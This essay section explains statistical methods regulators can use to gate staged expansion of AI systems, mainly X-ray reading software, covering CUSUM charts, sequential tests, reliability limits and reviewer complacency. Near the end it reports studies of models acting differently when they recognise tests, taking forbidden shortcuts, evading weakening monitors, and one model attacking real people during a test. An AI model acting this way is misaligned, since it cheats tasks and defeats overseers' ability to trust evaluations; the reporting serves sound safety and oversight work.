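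The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that a control chart would not flag. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. For the X-ray software, the rule might be to add each month's misses to a running total, subtract 7, and reset any negative total to zero. Three months with 9, 10 and 11 misses would give totals of 2, 5 and 9. With an alarm set at 8, the alarm would go off in the third month, although no single month had reached 12 misses.

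Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but risks missing more declines. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on risk models for 16 diseases, with a deliberate shift halfway through each of 48 runs. A sensitive setting detected the shift in 41 runs but gave at least one false alarm in 11. Doubling the threshold reduced the runs with false alarms to three and the detections to 38. When the chart detected the shift, it took an average of 2.9 periods instead of 1.5.

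Two dangerous misses in a whole stage are too few for these charts to show a trend, so the regulator also needs to track something more common. If radiologists disagree with the AI on 5% of 10,000 readings a month, a rise to 6% means 100 extra disagreements, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 22. But a rise in disagreement can have several causes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM charts for a different disagreement, between clinicians and an AI "judge" that scores another system's work, and warns that a rise could come from the judge, the clinical system or a change in the patients.

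Few companies seem to have planned for any of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Checking until the system passes

Frequent checks help catch a decline, but they can also make a gate too easy to pass. Letting a company start again after each failed run makes an unsafe system more likely to pass (see the first section). Letting the company apply as soon as any 3,000 readings in a row contain no dangerous miss is worse. A system with a true rate of exactly 1 dangerous miss per 1,000 readings would then have a 37% chance of passing within 10,000 readings and an 81% chance within 30,000. This can happen without any cheating, because a long enough record of an unsafe system will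 usually contain a lucky stretch.

The simplest protection is to fix in advance when the count starts and ends. A sequential test is more flexible. It allows a check after every reading, with a pass mark set high enough to account for the repeated checks. The best-known version, the sequential probability-ratio test, compares two possible failure rates and keeps a running score of which fits the record better.

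For the X-ray software, the unsafe rate of dangerous misses might be 1 in 1,000 readings and the safe rate 1 in 10,000. A dangerous miss is ten times as likely at the unsafe rate, so each one subtracts 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, from the system's score. Each clean reading adds 0.0009, the difference between the two rates. The system passes if its score reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. The threshold of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, which keeps the chance of passing an unsafe system or failing a safe one to about 5% each.

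A system with no misses passes after about 3,270 readings, and one with a single miss passes after about 5,830. A system fails if it has two misses in the first 1,800 readings. A safe system needs about 4,000 readings on average. A system whose miss rate falls between the two rates can go a long time without passing or failing, so the regulator also has to set a maximum length for the test.

The same test can be used to watch for a decline after expansion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that researchers have applied it in hindsight to the unusually high death rates in children's heart surgery at a Bristol hospital, and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of them.

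### What a clean record cannot prove

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much anyone can learn about software just from watching it run without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, their result is simple. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

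*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. The same formula works for X-rays. After 3,000 clean readings, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is one half, and the chance that the next 15,000 will be is one in six. Aviation regulators want roughly a billion hours without a failure from critical systems. An observer would need to have already seen a billion clean hours to give even odds of a billion more, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to log that many.

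Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it already provides most of the confidence needed. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who tests software for a thousand hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million more without failure. That person must have been almost as confident of the million hours before the test as after it.

Finding and fixing faults runs into the same difficulty. In one command and control system that the paper analyses, engineers made a fix after each failure. By the 40th failure, the software's total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times the estimate at that point. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only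 once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at other evidence, including a developer's past successes and mathematical proofs about the software. They found that each kind could add some confidence, but all of it together still fell far short of the strictest requirements. This matters most where a single failure can kill hundreds of people. A limit of 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 X-rays, by contrast, can readily be checked by direct measurement.

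### Using what engineers knew beforehand

A new system usually comes with some evidence in its favour, but that evidence may be wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave an example with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models crash no more than once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong. After 500 flights without a crash, the passenger can be fairly sure that the model is not one of the bad ones, and the risk falls to about 7 in a million.

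In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation proved badly wrong.

The calculation for the airliner is an example of Bayesian inference, which starts from an opinion held before seeing the evidence (the prior) and updates it. The prior is the weak point, because a full one gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend all those numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% sure this system has no dangerous fault". The result is the most pessimistic conclusion that fits both the statements and the record.

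Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply this to staged expansion by asking how much further a system may run before the chance of a mishap becomes too high. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the X-ray software has no dangerous fault. The software has made 3,000 clean readings, and the next stage would have 15,000.

If there is a fault after all, the most worrying failure rate is an intermediate one, because a high rate would have shown up already and a very low one would cause little trouble in the next stage. The worst case is about 1 in 8,400. A system with that rate has a 70% chance of a clean first stage and an 83% chance of at least one miss in the next. The chance that the system has a fault, passes the first stage cleanly and then has a miss in the next is therefore 10% × 70% × 83%, or 5.8%. Dividing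 by the 97% chance of a clean first stage gives 6%, so the assessor can be at least 94% confident that the next stage will be clean.

The next table shows how sure the assessor must have been before the first stage to end up 95% confident in the next one.

| Size of the next stage, compared with the clean record so far | Confidence needed at the outset that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
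| One fifth | 50% |
| The same | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 100 times | 95% |

A record of stable performance can partly justify a modest expansion of use, but the case for a huge expansion depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand. This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's result.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than a constant one. If a clean year justifies five times as much further operation, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years. A fleet that has grown at a steady rate from the start, and keeps growing at that rate, will reach the same amount in less than a year and a half. If a factory then doubles its output, the permitted period shrinks again. Regulators who grant permission for a fixed period could easily overlook this.

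The method depends on strong assumptions. Each case must have the same chance of a mishap, regardless of what happened in the others. Future cases must resemble past ones, and neither the system nor its use may change for the worse. The method is therefore much better for justifying more of the same use, such as more readings at the same hospitals, than for justifying use with a new group of patients or with less review.

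Bishop and colleagues think this approach suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a truck in a mine, where it is believable that the vehicle very probably has no dangerous fault. For cars on public roads, they suggest using it only early on, and assuming that the failure rate is too low to matter over that period rather than that the cars have no faults. A related analysis reduces Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death to 69 million, but only for someone already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

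A single mishap removes all the confidence gained, a rule that Bishop and colleagues defend for the early period. A car that met a target of less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one in its first 100,000, so an accident that early is a strong warning that the car misses the target. Later, even a safe fleet will have some accidents, so the regulator has to go back to counting them.

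Doubts about whether tests are independent can be just as damaging. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that they are. As clean tests accumulate, the most pessimistic confidence in the software's reliability then rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero. One explanation is that a very long clean run may mean the tests keep repeating each other.

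### A worked gate

When a failure is common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate in small numbers, a regulator can base the condition for expansion on the upper bound alone. The first section compared two rules for a limit of 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 readings. The table shows the chance of passing under each rule for a wider range of systems.

| True rate of dangerous misses | No misses in 3,000 readings | Up to two misses in 6,300 readings |
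|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 97% |

Even under the longer test, a system with half the permitted failure rate is more likely to fail the test than pass it. The regulator should therefore set the limit well above the failure rate it hopes to see, or accept a much longer test.

Next, the regulator has to decide how large the new stage may be. If the bound on the rate of dangerous misses is 1 in 1,000, a system exactly at that bound would average five misses in 5,000 readings, with a 38% chance of more than five. If the regulator can tolerate at most five and wants to be 95% sure that such a system stays within that limit, it would have to cap the stage at about 2,600 readings.

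Suppose the system passed the gate with two misses and then misses nothing in the 5,000-reading stage. It now has two misses in 11,300 readings, so the bound falls to about 1 in 1,800 and the next stage can have nearly 9,000 readings. This works only if radiologists keep checking every reading, though they can do so after the result has gone out. Checking a random tenth would save them time but delay expansion, because only 500 of the 5,000 readings would count and the next stage could have only about 5,400.

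### When to step back

The regulator should set the step-back trigger before the stage begins, so that nobody is choosing it while trying to explain away a bad result. In the stage of 5,000 readings, for example, a third dangerous miss could return the system to having every result checked before it goes out. A system with a true dangerous-miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 1.4% chance of triggering the step-back during the stage, while a system at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would have an 88% chance. A system that had worsened to 1 in 500 would reach its third miss after 1,500 readings on average.

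A death or an unexplained severe miss should trigger the step back immediately. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* suggests similar triggers for a review: crossing a statistical threshold, the return of a known failure, or a report of serious harm.

If radiologists checked only a tenth of the readings, this trigger would come far too late, because about 30 misses would have occurred by the time they found three. Acting on the first miss found would help, but a system at the limit would still have a 61% chance of completing the stage with no misses found.

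Returning to an earlier stage also requires a working fallback. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that switching off an AI judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard, and advises checking the fallback before release. Similarly, a hospital that has let its radiologists go can't safely move its X-ray software back a stage. Before each gate opens, the regulator could require the hospital to show that it has enough radiologists to return to full checking within a day.

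### Why a good record may not carry over

#### New conditions

A change in the mix of cases can raise the failure rate even if the software performs as before on each kind of case. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous miss in 1 of 10,000 images from fixed machines and 1 of 500 from portable ones. At a clinic where 5% of images come from portable machines, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,100. On hospital wards where 40% do, it is about 1 in 1,200. With separate rates for each type of machine, the regulator can predict this increase before the AI is used on the wards. It cannot predict the effect of a condition that nobody recorded or that has never come up.

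*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much a system's past record counts as evidence in new conditions. In its example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations are rarer in summer (9% of the total instead of 14%), so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping. The old record should count for even less when the new conditions are harder. In practice, this means testing the system again in the new conditions and shortening the test a little to account for its old record.

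#### Less human review

While people check the AI's work, patient outcomes depend on both the AI and its reviewers. If the AI makes a dangerous miss in 1 reading in 500 and radiologists catch nine out of ten of these misses, 1 reading in 5,000 exposes a patient to a dangerous miss. Without the radiologists, the rate would be ten times as high.

The remedy is to record the AI's answer before anyone corrects it and to judge the AI on that answer. This is easy when the AI reads X-rays but harder when it drives a car, because a safe outcome after a human driver brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone then has to reconstruct what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked, and that the result depends on the simulation.

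#### Reviewers who stop looking

A radiologist who reads 50 X-rays a day with an AI that makes one dangerous miss in 1,000 will encounter a miss about once every 20 working days. The radiologist could easily start trusting the AI, and its record would then seem to improve. If the AI makes five misses a month and the radiologists' catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, recorded misses fall from four to two. Agreement rates, which Utah relies on, have the same weakness, since a physician who approved everything would give the AI a perfect score.

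The hospital can measure radiologists' attention by mixing in old X-rays whose diagnosis is already certain. If radiologists catch only 10 of 20 planted misses, the true number of misses is probably about twice the recorded number. The planted cases also give radiologists a reason to keep looking. These cases must be hard to tell from real ones, and staff must remove them before they affect a patient's care.

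#### Copies that fail together

A hospital might replace its human reviewer with a second AI. If each AI misses 1 in 100 abnormal X-rays, both will probably miss more than the 1 in 10,000 predicted by multiplying their error rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even when separate teams write two versions of a program, the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Suppose all the misses occur among the hardest tenth of abnormal X-rays, and each AI independently misses one in ten of those. Each still misses 1 in 100 abnormal X-rays overall, but both miss 1 in 1,000, ten times the 1 in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent across all abnormal X-rays. Two copies of the same model would miss exactly the same images, so both would miss 1 in 100. The regulator should therefore run both systems on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

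Running identical copies of a system also makes its record look broader than it is. A thousand cars driving for one day cover the same distance as one car driving for a thousand days, but they are tested in only one day's weather. Any fault that depends on the date or season could affect all of them at once. Releasing the system to a few sites at a time limits the damage, and requiring a minimum number of months in each stage makes such faults more likely to appear while the deployment is still small.

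#### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose AI model that reads instructions and reasons about them can sometimes tell a test from ordinary work, which an X-ray classifier cannot do. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test record may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a quick and tentative experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%.

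Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did, and the right and wrong purposes moved the results in opposite directions. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

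Developers do not yet measure well how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no indication of how much this changed behaviour, or in which direction.

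Monitoring in real use, the obvious alternative, is also becoming harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

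A regulator can judge a model by records of its actions in ordinary work and their results, giving less weight to the model's explanations. Bad behaviour in a test should count even if the model notes in its reasoning that the setting may be simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends this after a model attacked real people during a test while often reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated.

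#### Independent measurement

Most of these remedies work better if someone other than the company carries them out. A company that chooses which cases to audit, or knows which ones are planted, can improve its figures without improving its system. The regulator could draw the random sample from the full log and send it to radiologists whom the company does not pay. They should not know what the AI concluded. The regulator could also keep a set of test cases that the developer never sees.

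Re-reading X-rays takes money and scarce expertise. A radiologist who re-reads 100 a day would need 63 working days to check the 6,300 in the worked example of a gate. The company could pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose and pay the radiologists.
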